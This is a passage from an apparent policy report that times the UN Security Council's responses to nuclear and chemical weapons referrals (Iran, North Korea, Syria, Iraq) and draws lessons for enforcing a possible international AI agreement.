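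The day after the referral, Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the committee that supervises UN sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The Council had set up this committee in Resolution 1737.

On 17 September, eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of the restored sanctions through a panel of experts. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (Massoud, 2026). The draft would have imposed no new penalty for the breaches the Board had just referred, so the veto shows that the two countries would not accept even monitoring of the existing sanctions.

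The veto led to a debate in the General Assembly on 1 October, under a rule that the Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto. The Assembly cannot override a veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president was to send the Council a summary of the discussion.

The Council met to discuss the nuclear case on 27 October, 48 days after the referral. Russia and China voted against the meeting but could not veto it because the decision was procedural. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi briefed the members and asked Iran for access. A United Nations summary records the same split on 9 June, three months before the referral, over whether to hold an earlier meeting on Iran,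 so the referral seems to have changed no votes.

No resolution or presidential statement in answer to the referral had appeared by 20 November.

### Iran's, Russia's and China's objections

The three governments argue first that the Council has no right to discuss the matter. Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, had a ten-year limit. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, China's representative told the Council in July 2026 that the resolution had "expired and terminated" on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had therefore concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. In another United Nations transcript, Iran's representative said that every mandate and reporting duty under the resolution had ended with it, leaving the Council no legal basis to discuss the issue under that agenda item.

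Russia takes the same view. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained of a "non-existent agenda item" in December 2025, quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). At the October 2026 meeting, he repeated that there were no procedural grounds for continuing, according to El Balad's Arabic report *Russia Refuses to Discuss the Iranian Nuclear File in the Security Council*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the same meeting that the IAEA, too, should stop examining the case, according to ABNA's Urdu report *Russia and China Oppose Sending Iran's Nuclear Case to the Security Council* (2026).

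Under Resolution 2231, the Council's consideration would end on that date only if the earlier sanctions had not returned by then. Western governments say snapback had restored them three weeks earlier, while Russia, China and Iran say it was invalid. Even if they are right, the 2026 referral may still be valid, because it rests on the IAEA Statute and the UN Charter rather than on Resolution 2231.

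A second objection is to the referral itself. In a joint statement on 9 September, Iran, Russia and China said that it "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, according to Arms Control Today. The legal claim is hard to reconcile with the Board's duty under the Statute to report. The complaint about politics has some force, because the Board waited 454 days, during which relations with Iran changed but the breach did not.

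Iran also argues that it cannot do what the Board asks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said the US and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran had not suspended its obligations. The argument has some weight for the bombed sites, but it does not apply to the 2025 finding, which concerned undeclared sites and came before the first strike. Grossi told the Council that Iran was also withholding access to facilities that nobody had attacked.

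China defended its September veto on political grounds. According to Global Issues, its deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, blamed the impasse on the US withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations. A legal ruling would not resolve that complaint, and China can cast a veto without giving a legal argument.

In November Iran told the IAEA that inspections would not resume while the United States was threatening it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. In October Grossi had told the Council that the agency's satellite and other remote monitoring showed no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed facilities, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. But Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors have never seen it. The agency does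 not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

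## How long did the Council take over chemical weapons in Syria?

The Security Council responded to a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013 with a binding resolution 37 days later. Over the following eleven years, international investigators blamed the Syrian government for at least nine more chemical attacks, and the Council imposed no penalty for any of them.

### A bargain in 37 days

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A UN team was already in the country investigating earlier allegations. Its findings reached the Council on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. In a note accompanying the United Nations' *Report on the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons in the Ghouta Area*, the Secretary-General described the use of chemical weapons "on a relatively large scale". The team did not name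 the attacker because its mandate did not cover that, as the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Report of the UN Investigation Mission* (2013) noted the next day.

By then the United States and Russia had decided what to do. US President Barack Obama had threatened air strikes and asked Congress to approve them. On 12 September Syria told the UN that it would start applying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had never joined. Two days later the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed in Geneva on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The two countries' ambassadors, Churkin and Power (2013), circulated the plan in *Letter dated 19 September 2013*. It committed both governments to draft a decision for the OPCW and then seek a Council resolution to reinforce it. Horner reports in *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* that the OPCW's Executive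 Council adopted its decision on 27 September and the Security Council adopted its resolution a few hours later.

The 37 days are therefore weak evidence of how fast the Council responds to an agency's referral, because there was no referral. The Convention took effect for Syria only on 14 October, so in August the OPCW had no breach of it to report. The Council's part took 13 days, from the Geneva agreement to the resolution, and by then Syria had accepted the plan and its main protector had helped write it.

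Obama (2013), in *The President's Weekly Address*, gave part of the credit to the "credible threat of U.S. military force". The timing supports this explanation, though he had an obvious interest in offering it. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) reports that France's foreign minister told the Council that Syria had until recently denied having chemical weapons. The British foreign secretary noted at the same meeting that the Council had not adopted a resolution on Syria for 17 months.

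The response also looks slower if counted from 27 March 2013, when the chair of the OPCW's Executive Council expressed "deep concern" about possible chemical attacks in Syria. That was 184 days before the resolution.

### What the Council promised in Resolution 2118

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118 (2013)* (2013), adopted unanimously, forbade Syria to use, make or keep chemical weapons and ordered it to admit inspectors to any site. It also endorsed the OPCW's timetable, which gave Syria a week to add to the list of weapons it had already submitted, until 1 November to destroy its production equipment, and until mid-2014 to eliminate everything else.

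Russia and the United States disagreed at once about what they had adopted. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, called the resolution legally binding. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the Council had not passed it under Chapter VII and that it allowed no coercive measures. Both were right in a sense, because the Council invoked Article 25 of the Charter, which makes its decisions binding, but attached no penalty.

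In paragraph 21, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. But it did not specify any measures or say who would judge whether a violation had taken place. It would need a second resolution to impose anything, and Russia could veto that. Lavrov had already told the Council that violations must be "100 per cent proven".

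The OPCW's Executive Council set itself a shorter deadline in *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). It promised to meet within 24 hours if the Director-General reported delay or a lack of cooperation by Syria, and to consider at that meeting whether to alert the Security Council. Article VIII of the Convention allows the Executive Council to do this directly, without waiting for the Conference, in cases of "particular gravity and urgency". However, the members added that the decision set no precedent.

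The last of Syria's about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, 306 days after the Ghouta attack. None of the nuclear referrals produced such a large physical result so quickly. But the OPCW could remove only what Syria had declared or inspectors had found, and its staff spent the next decade questioning gaps in the declaration.

### Chlorine, and the search for a culprit

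In April 2014, before the removal was complete, reports began to emerge that helicopters were dropping containers of chlorine on villages in rebel-held areas. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine because it is a common industrial chemical, used to purify water among other things. But using it as a weapon breaks the Convention, which Syria had joined by then.

The table follows one of these attacks, on the village of Talmenes. From 2017 on, the rows concern the wider case against Syria.

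| Step | Date | Days since the Talmenes attack |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW fact-finders confirm repeated use of chlorine | 10 September 2014 | 142 |
| OPCW Executive Council expresses "serious concern" | 4 February 2015 | 289 |
| Resolution 2209 condemns the use of chlorine | 6 March 2015 | 319 |
| Resolution 2235 creates a body to name those responsible | 7 August 2015 | 473 |
| That body blames Syrian forces for Talmenes | 24 August 2016 | 856 |
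| Russia and China veto sanctions | 28 February 2017 | 1,044 |
| The body's mandate runs out | 17 November 2017 | 1,306 |
| OPCW suspends Syria's voting rights | 21 April 2021 | 2,557 |
| The Syrian government falls, with no Council sanctions over chemical attacks | 8 December 2024 | 3,884 |

An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated the alleged chlorine attacks and concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that chlorine had been used repeatedly and systematically. The Council received the OPCW's decision on the findings on 25 February 2015 and adopted Resolution 2209 nine days later. The resolution condemned the use of chlorine and again threatened measures under Chapter VII, but it did not identify who was responsible. Ten days after its adoption, chlorine attacks hit the towns of Sarmin and Qmenas.

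The fact-finders had no authority to say who was responsible for an attack, so the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, in *Resolution 2235 (2015)*. Its job was to identify those behind any attack that the fact-finders had confirmed or thought likely. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, but only after months of negotiation between the United States and Russia, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UNSC Passes Historic Resolution but Overlooks Justice*.

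The Council gave the Secretary-General 20 days to propose how the Mechanism should work and intended to reply within five days, but it missed its own target. The UN's disarmament office published *Secretary-General welcomes authorisation by Security Council* (2015) on 11 September, 35 days after the resolution. The Mechanism became fully operational in mid-November and was supposed to report within 90 days. It delivered its first report roughly on time, in February 2016, but blamed nobody.

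The investigators first assigned blame in their third report, which the Secretary-General sent to the Council with his *Letter dated 24 August 2016*. They had examined nine attacks. According to a United Nations summary (2016), they found enough information to blame Syrian forces for the attacks on Talmenes and Sarmin, and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack on Marea. They did not reach a conclusion on the other six in that report, but that autumn they also blamed Syrian forces for the one on Qmenas.

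### The vetoes of 2017

France and Britain circulated a sanctions draft in mid-December 2016. According to Security Council Report's *Draft Resolution Imposing Sanctions Regarding the Use and Production of Chemical Weapons* (2017), it proposed a travel ban on eleven people, an asset freeze on them and ten organisations, an embargo on arms and on chlorine intended for weapons, and limits on selling helicopters to the government. Russia offered a rival text outside Chapter VII. France and Britain then paused the talks in January to find out what the incoming Trump administration wanted, and the United States later joined them as a sponsor.

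The Council voted on the draft on 28 February 2017, 1,250 days after it had promised measures in Resolution 2118. Nine members supported the draft, Russia, China and Bolivia opposed it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

The opponents mostly disputed the evidence. According to the United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution*, Russia's representative said the Mechanism had relied on "suspicious sources", and China's said it was too early to reach a conclusion. Ethiopia complained that the investigators claimed to have only "sufficient information", a weaker standard than sufficient evidence. Egypt and Bolivia objected that the sponsors, not the Mechanism, had chosen the names on the sanctions list.

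The last objection was fair. Finding that an air force dropped chlorine does not prove that a particular official or company was involved, and Egypt said that the Council normally set up a committee to assess such evidence first. But even if the sponsors had met this objection by removing the list, Russia would probably still have vetoed the rest. It had opposed punishing the Syrian government throughout the war, and this was its seventh veto on Syria.

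On 4 April 2017, 35 days after the vote, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Eight days later, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have condemned the attack and demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government on 26 October, 205 days after the attack. This was faster than in the Talmenes case, partly because the Mechanism already existed when the attack happened.

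Two days before the Joint Investigative Mechanism reported its finding on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the Mechanism's mandate, though eleven members voted for it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia blocked a second attempt on 16 November, its tenth veto on Syria according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The next day it also vetoed a 30-day extension proposed by Japan, as UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* reports. The mandate ran out that night, 22 days after the finding.

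Russia had supported the Mechanism's creation but now rejected its findings and wanted major changes to how it worked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Some of the criticism was valid, since the investigators had decided that visiting Khan Shaykhun was too dangerous. But closing the Mechanism did not improve the evidence, and Japan's proposed 30-day extension would have given the Council time to discuss changes.

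### The OPCW names those responsible

For the next seven months no international body had a mandate to name those responsible for new chemical attacks in Syria on behalf of the Council or the OPCW. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation that mandate. Russia voted against but had no veto there. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which first investigated three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

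The team published its first report on 8 April 2020, 1,111 days after the earliest of the three attacks. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The suspension came 378 days after the report and 1,489 days after the first attack.

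The suspension was the first penalty any international body had imposed on the Syrian state under the Convention. Syria lost some influence in The Hague but no money or weapons. The Security Council took no measures in response to this report or later ones. In January 2023 the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, 1,756 days earlier. The United States, Britain and France had responded to that attack with air strikes within a week.

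### Why attribution took years

In the nuclear cases, once inspectors found a violation, they usually knew who was responsible, because a government answers for the nuclear plants and material on its territory. For example, once they had established that Natanz was an enrichment plant, it was clear that Iran was responsible for it.

In a civil war, several armed groups may be able to carry out a gas attack, and each can accuse another of staging it. That suspicion had some basis in Syria, where the Mechanism found that the Islamic State had used mustard gas. Investigators had to work out what had landed, where it had come from and who controlled that place at the time, often using samples and witnesses that had reached them through one side in the war.

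But the technical work explains only part of the delay. Of the 856 days between the Talmenes attack and the finding against Syrian forces, 473 passed before anyone had a mandate to identify the culprit. For the first Ltamenah attack, 460 of the 1,111 days passed before the OPCW had its own mandate to name the attacker. A permanent team with the power to attribute attacks could have started much sooner.

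Splitting the question in two also gave Russia more chances to obstruct. The Council had to agree to create the Mechanism, to keep renewing it, and then to act on its findings. Russia would probably have blocked sanctions even if attribution had been faster. But doubts about the evidence gave Ethiopia and Kazakhstan a reason to abstain, which left Russia less isolated when it used its veto.

An AI agreement could face either kind of case. If inspectors find a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, they will know which government to hold responsible. Responsibility would be much harder to assign for a run spread over rented chips in several countries, or for a dangerous model posted online anonymously.

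### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, on 8 December 2024. By then, 4,090 days had passed since Resolution 2118, and the Council had not carried out the threat it made in that resolution. As with North Korea's first referral, the count ends without a Council penalty because something other than the Council changed the situation.

The new government invited the OPCW in. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus in February 2025, and in March Syria's foreign minister promised the OPCW's Executive Council to destroy whatever was left of the programme. Inspectors began visiting sites that Assad's government had never declared. The OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, several times as many as Syria had declared. In October 2025 the Executive Council approved faster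 procedures for destroying any remaining weapons where inspectors found them.

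## Where did the time go, and how fast can the Council move?

Iran's first case and North Korea's second took almost equally long, at 1,447 and 1,459 days from the public announcement of a secret programme to the first binding measure. But 88 per cent of the time in Iran's case passed before the referral, while 92 per cent of the time in North Korea's passed after it.

The numbers in brackets in the table are days since the previous step. For open cases, the last column gives a minimum, counted to the event that ended the matter or to late 2026 (7 October for Syria's reactor, 20 November for Iran).

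| Case | Detection | Finding | Referral | First Council output | First binding measure | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 7 July 1991 | 18 July 1991 (11) | Same day | 15 August 1991 (28) | Same day | 39 |
| North Korea, first | July 1992 | 1 April 1993 (about 270) | Same day | 8 April 1993 (7) | None before the 1994 deal | Unfinished, about 840 |
| North Korea, second | 16 October 2002 | 12 February 2003 (119) | Same day | 15 July 2006 (1,249) | 14 October 2006 (91) | 1,459 |
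| Iran, first | 14 August 2002 | 24 September 2005 (1,137) | 4 February 2006 (133) | 29 March 2006 (53) | 31 July 2006 (124) | 1,447 |
| Syria, reactor | 6 September 2007 | 9 June 2011 (1,372) | Same day | None | None | Unfinished, 6,971 |
| Iran, second | 2019 | 12 June 2025 (about 6 years) | 9 September 2026 (454) | None | None | Unfinished, about 7 years |
| Syria, sarin at Ghouta | 21 August 2013 | None | None | 27 September 2013 (37) | Same day | 37 |
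| Syria, chlorine | 10 September 2014 | None, only "serious concern", 4 February 2015 (147) | OPCW decision reaches the Council, 25 February 2015 (21) | 6 March 2015 (9) | No new measure before Assad fell | Unfinished, 3,742 |

### Stage by stage

The time from detection to a finding ranged from 11 days to about six years. Iraq's 11 days were exceptional because the inspectors had unusual powers and Iraq had just confessed. In the other nuclear cases, the IAEA spent months or years asking for explanations and gathering evidence, and in Iran's case its Board also waited for negotiations.

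A gap between finding and referral occurs only when the Board chooses to wait. There was no gap in four of the six nuclear cases, while Iran's two gaps total 587 days.

After a referral, the Council has responded either within weeks or not for years. Its first output took 7, 9, 28 and 53 days in four cases and 1,249 days in a fifth, and it has never produced one on Syria's reactor. Iran's second case has gone 72 days without an output, longer than any of the four fast cases took.

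The Council's first output may not be followed soon by a binding measure. North Korea's first referral led to a statement within a week but no binding measure.

In every nuclear case except Iran's, most of the delay came after the referral. Far more time passed after the referral than before it in both North Korean cases and the case of Syria's reactor. Iraq's case was short, but it spent 28 of its 39 days with the Council.

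Great-power disagreement seems to have delayed the Council more than procedure has. Of the 322 days between Iran's first referral and the first sanctions, about 93 were waiting periods that the members had agreed on: a month for ElBaradei's March report, 30 days for his next one, and a month for Iran to comply. Governments used most of the rest to bargain over texts and offers, while scheduling meetings and votes took very little. Disagreement also caused some of the delay before the referral, since the European governments had put off referring Iran in order to get a finding that Russia and China would not oppose.

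Still, the veto is itself a procedural rule. The 2017 sanctions draft on Syria had the nine votes it needed, and the September 2026 draft on Iran had eleven, so both would have passed without the veto. Procedure also lets members who disagree leave a referral unanswered, as they have with Syria's reactor. The legal scholar Anna Spain (2013) argues that the Council should have a duty to decide whether to act on a crisis, as a court does.

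### How much weight the numbers can bear

The six nuclear referrals have produced only three binding measures, after 28, 177 and 1,340 days. The median of those three is 177 days, but it leaves out the cases that are still open. Survival analysis, a set of methods for studying waiting times when some have not yet ended, includes each open case for as long as it has lasted.

At 28 days, one of six waiting cases received a measure. By day 177, Iran's second case had dropped out of the count, because it is only 72 days old, and one of the remaining four received a measure. By day 1,340, the 1994 deal had removed North Korea's first case, and one of the last two received a measure. The estimated share still waiting after that day is

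$$\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.31$$

The share was still 0.63 just before day 1,340, so the estimated median is 1,340 days, more than seven times the figure for the finished cases alone. With so few cases, a single different outcome could change this estimate by years.

The starting points are also open to dispute. Iran's first case could start in November 2003, when ElBaradei reported the breaches in full, instead of August 2002. Even with the later start, 82 per cent of the time to a binding measure falls before the referral. Iraq's result depends more on the starting date. If the count starts at the first refusal of access on 23 June 1991, 25 days fall before the referral and 28 after it.

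The record omits cases that were never referred to the Council. Board members who expect a veto may decide that a referral is pointless, and if this happens often, the record makes the Council look faster than it is. The record also omits governments that gave way early to avoid a referral, and counting them would make the whole system look better.

### The Council at its fastest

On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 660, which condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. It imposed sanctions four days later. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks but imposed no measures. It ordered all states to cut off terrorist financing on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks.

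The Council has also answered each of North Korea's six nuclear tests with sanctions.

| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | 8 |

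The Council took an average of 32 days to adopt a resolution after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests. In 2006 its members saved time partly by agreeing to a weaker resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korean Test Provokes Widespread Condemnation*, the United States wanted to ban all conventional arms transfers to North Korea and to leave out a reference to Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force, but China and Russia disagreed and prevailed.

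The two slow responses of 2016 came with heavier sanctions. Resolution 2270 barred states from supplying aviation fuel and Resolution 2321 banned mineral exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. DW's *Unresolvable nuclear standoff with N. Korea* describes Resolution 2270 as 19 pages long and the heaviest extension of the sanctions up to then. The eight-day response in 2017 fits this pattern less well, but the Council had banned coal and iron exports only five weeks earlier, after two missile tests, so its members had probably done much of the bargaining already.

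In all these cases, nobody seriously disputed that the event had happened, and no permanent member was willing to shield whoever was responsible. North Korea announced its tests, and China, its closest ally, voted for sanctions each time. The Council also did not have to wait for an inspection agency to investigate, make a finding and refer the case. That process took at least about four months in every nuclear case except Iraq's.

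A public, undisputed violation is not always enough to make the Council act. When North Korea launched two medium-range missiles on 26 March 2014, the Council's members met the next day. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)*, they agreed only on a few points for their president to give the press, which condemned the launches and promised further consultation. A violator also may not be isolated. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea after it resumed testing long-range missiles. Ungar's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* describes a wider split, with some governments pushing to scale back UN sanctions while others try to preserve them.

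### What research on the Council's speed has found

Civil wars provide many more cases than arms control does. *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) covers 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 through 2016. It measures the time from when an episode became active, meaning that it killed at least 25 people a year, to the first formal Council meeting on it. Just under 30 per cent of the episodes reached the agenda. The average wait was just over three years. This is an underestimate, because the calculation treats conflicts that had not reached the agenda by the end as if they had reached it that day.

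To find out what speeds up or delays a meeting, Binder and Golub used a Cox model, a common form of survival analysis:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here $h$ is the rate at which conflicts still off the agenda at time $t$ get onto it, $h_0$ is the rate for a baseline conflict, $x$ is a feature of the conflict and $\beta$ is its estimated effect. For a conflict in a country that borders a permanent member, $\beta$ is −1.621. Since $e^{-1.621}$ is about 0.2, the rate is 80 per cent lower than for an otherwise similar conflict elsewhere. It is about 70 per cent lower if at least two permanent members are allied with the country, and 89 per cent lower for each standard-deviation increase in arms supplies from the permanent members.

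These effects are striking because the permanent members have no veto over the agenda. The data cannot show whether they kept these conflicts off it or whether other members saw no point in a meeting that a veto would make useless. Elected members also affect the rate, which roughly triples when four or more of them are allied with the country. Each additional 212 civilian deaths in a year raises the rate by about 67 per cent.

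Lundgren and Klamberg (2022), in *Selective Attention*, found by contrast that the Council was more likely to discuss a conflict when the permanent members had divergent interests in the country. They compared 5,830 formal meetings with a list of every country that had an internal armed conflict in each year from 1989 to 2019. Of 84 such countries, the Council discussed only 43. The probability that it discussed a conflict in a given year was four percentage points higher when divergence was fairly high than when it was fairly low. They suggest that a meeting is easy to get and that a member may want one even if it expects to lose the vote, as Western governments did over Syria.

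Binder and Golub had found that divisions among the permanent members slow a conflict's path to the agenda, at least in its first weeks. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Binder and Golub used the members' general voting record at the UN and timed the first meeting, while Lundgren and Klamberg used the members' ties to the particular country and counted any meeting that year. The October 2026 meeting on Iran fits Lundgren and Klamberg's finding, since it was held despite Russian and Chinese votes against it, though disagreement has so far prevented a decision.

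The wait between a first meeting and a decision can also be long. *Where do Peacekeepers go* (Kroeker, 2023) examines ten civil wars in which the Council eventually authorised a peace operation. The Council took an average of 25.5 months from first discussing a war to authorising the operation, with waits ranging from less than one month for Abyei in Sudan to more than eight years for Burundi. Burundi and the Central African Republic pull the average up, and the median is about 11 months. These figures leave out conflicts that never got an operation, which were 20 of the 42 civil conflicts that had reached the Council's agenda since the Cold War.

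There may be further delay after the Council decides. Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman studied 28 UN peacekeeping operations and found that deployment depends on the incentives and constraints of the countries that provide the troops, since the UN has no standing army. The Council also depends on UN member states to carry out sanctions.

Civil wars are an imperfect guide to arms control, because in arms control an agency's referral gives the Council a formal reason to meet. But ties to permanent members probably have a similar effect in both, because the same governments sit on the Council, with the same reasons to protect their partners.

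### Which AI violations would get a fast response?

Seismic stations around the world can detect a nuclear test, and the country responsible usually boasts about it. A secret training run produces no comparable signal. The evidence would more likely be electricity readings, chip counts and intelligence reports, and the accused government could claim that the run was below the limit or that the chips were doing something else. Such evidence would resemble the plutonium samples of 1992, which convinced the inspectors without settling how much plutonium was missing. A training run also causes none of the casualties that seem to push civil wars onto the Council's agenda.

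Harm caused by a forbidden system after deployment would be more visible. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, the blackout would be undeniable, but the responsible government might claim that the system wasn't its own. The Council could then argue for years over who was responsible, as it did over the use of chlorine in Syria.

A violation would be clearest if a government openly announced a forbidden model or expelled the agency's inspectors. Even then, the Council might not act quickly. After North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, the Council adopted no resolution in response for more than three years.

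An AI violation would therefore probably have to be open and alarming, and committed by a state that no permanent member wanted to protect. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, fail the last condition because both are permanent members. A smaller state training a forbidden model on its own territory might meet it, unless that state was a close ally of either country or bought its chips from one of them.

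## Was the response fast enough even for nuclear weapons?

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having the material for a bomb. In Iran's first case, the Council imposed sanctions 322 days after the referral. At that pace, sanctions would have come 43 days before the year ran out, but only if inspectors had detected the breach and the Board had referred it on the first day. Most other deadlines in nuclear control are much shorter than a year.

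### The first plan for early warning

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted to bring atomic energy under international control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed that an international authority should own the world's nuclear plants and stocks and spread them across several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant. According to the report, this would be a "clear signal of warlike intent" and would leave other nations able to act, "either alone or in concert".

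The plan did not depend on an international body making a quick decision. Other countries could take over the plants on their own territory, and the consultants expected the warning to give the United States time to prepare for atomic war. They did not say how much time, but they thought even a country with all the theoretical knowledge would need many years to produce weapons.

Governments never adopted the plan. Plants stayed under national control, so inspectors had to look for violations that would have been obvious under international ownership.

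### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, thought governments were paying too much attention to detection. His RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), examined whether the risk of detection would deter a violator who did not also fear the consequences. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, January 1961). Its main claim, quoted in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), is that a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

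Iklé distinguished responses that merely restore the earlier military balance from responses that leave the violator worse off. If other countries only restore the balance, a violator has little to lose by trying. The calculation below is not Iklé's, but it follows from his argument. Let $G$ be the gain from a violation, $p$ the probability of detection and $C$ the cost of any punishment. If detection also takes away the gain, cheating pays on average when

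$$(1-p)\,G > p\,C$$

If the response comes in time to deny the violator the gain but carries no further punishment, cheating pays unless detection is certain. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, adding a punishment worth just over 11 per cent of the gain to a timely response is enough to deter cheating. If the response comes after the violator has secured the gain, cheating pays when $G > pC$, where $G$ is the gain, $p$ is the chance of detection and $C$ is the punishment. At the same chance of detection, the punishment must then be worth at least 111 per cent of the gain, ten times as much as with a timely response.

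Iklé doubted governments would respond harshly. He expected sanctions to be hard to sustain and to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might hold back to protect policies it considered more important than the violation, much as the European governments did in 2003 when they resisted referring Iran to the Security Council.

Roberts notes that Iklé hardly foresaw the Security Council's role in enforcement. The Council makes a joint response possible, but many of the states whose support it needs may have little at stake. Middle Eastern governments, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Iklé may have been too pessimistic about sanctions, though. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief US negotiator with North Korea in 1994, thought sanctions were instrumental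 in that year's deal, even though the Council had only discussed them.

### How quickly inspectors are supposed to notice

The IAEA's model inspection agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but doesn't define either term. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group supplied numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

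A significant quantity is roughly enough material to make a bomb possible. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn that material into finished metal bomb parts. A timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises its share from the 0.7 per cent found in nature. The table uses the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

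| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (20% or more), as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

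The conversion times assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested its methods and made the other parts of the bomb. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the quantities and conversion times but has no entry for the fixed goals. The agency now plans inspections around each state's possible routes to a bomb.

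The agency's goals cover only detection and leave no time for a response. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline for detecting the diversion, and the agency could still meet its goal.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, checked the agency's shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, against the making of the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that Los Alamos made the bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less in July 1945, so the agency's figure seemed reasonable to him. He concluded that this was too little time even for the agency's staff to write a report and the Board to send it to the Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. The one-month goal had the same problem.

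The agency could reply that few states will have everything ready in advance, and that the prospect of discovery within a month may deter them. But if Iklé was right, that prospect will deter only states that expect discovery to bring a response.

### How the one-year standard worked

In April 2015 the White House estimated that Iran needed two to three months to acquire enough material for one weapon. The deal was to extend this breakout time to at least a year, for at least ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* gives the amount needed for one weapon as 25 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90 per cent.

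The estimate depends mainly on how many centrifuges a state can run, how much work each one does, and how far the state has already enriched its uranium. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The work needed is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

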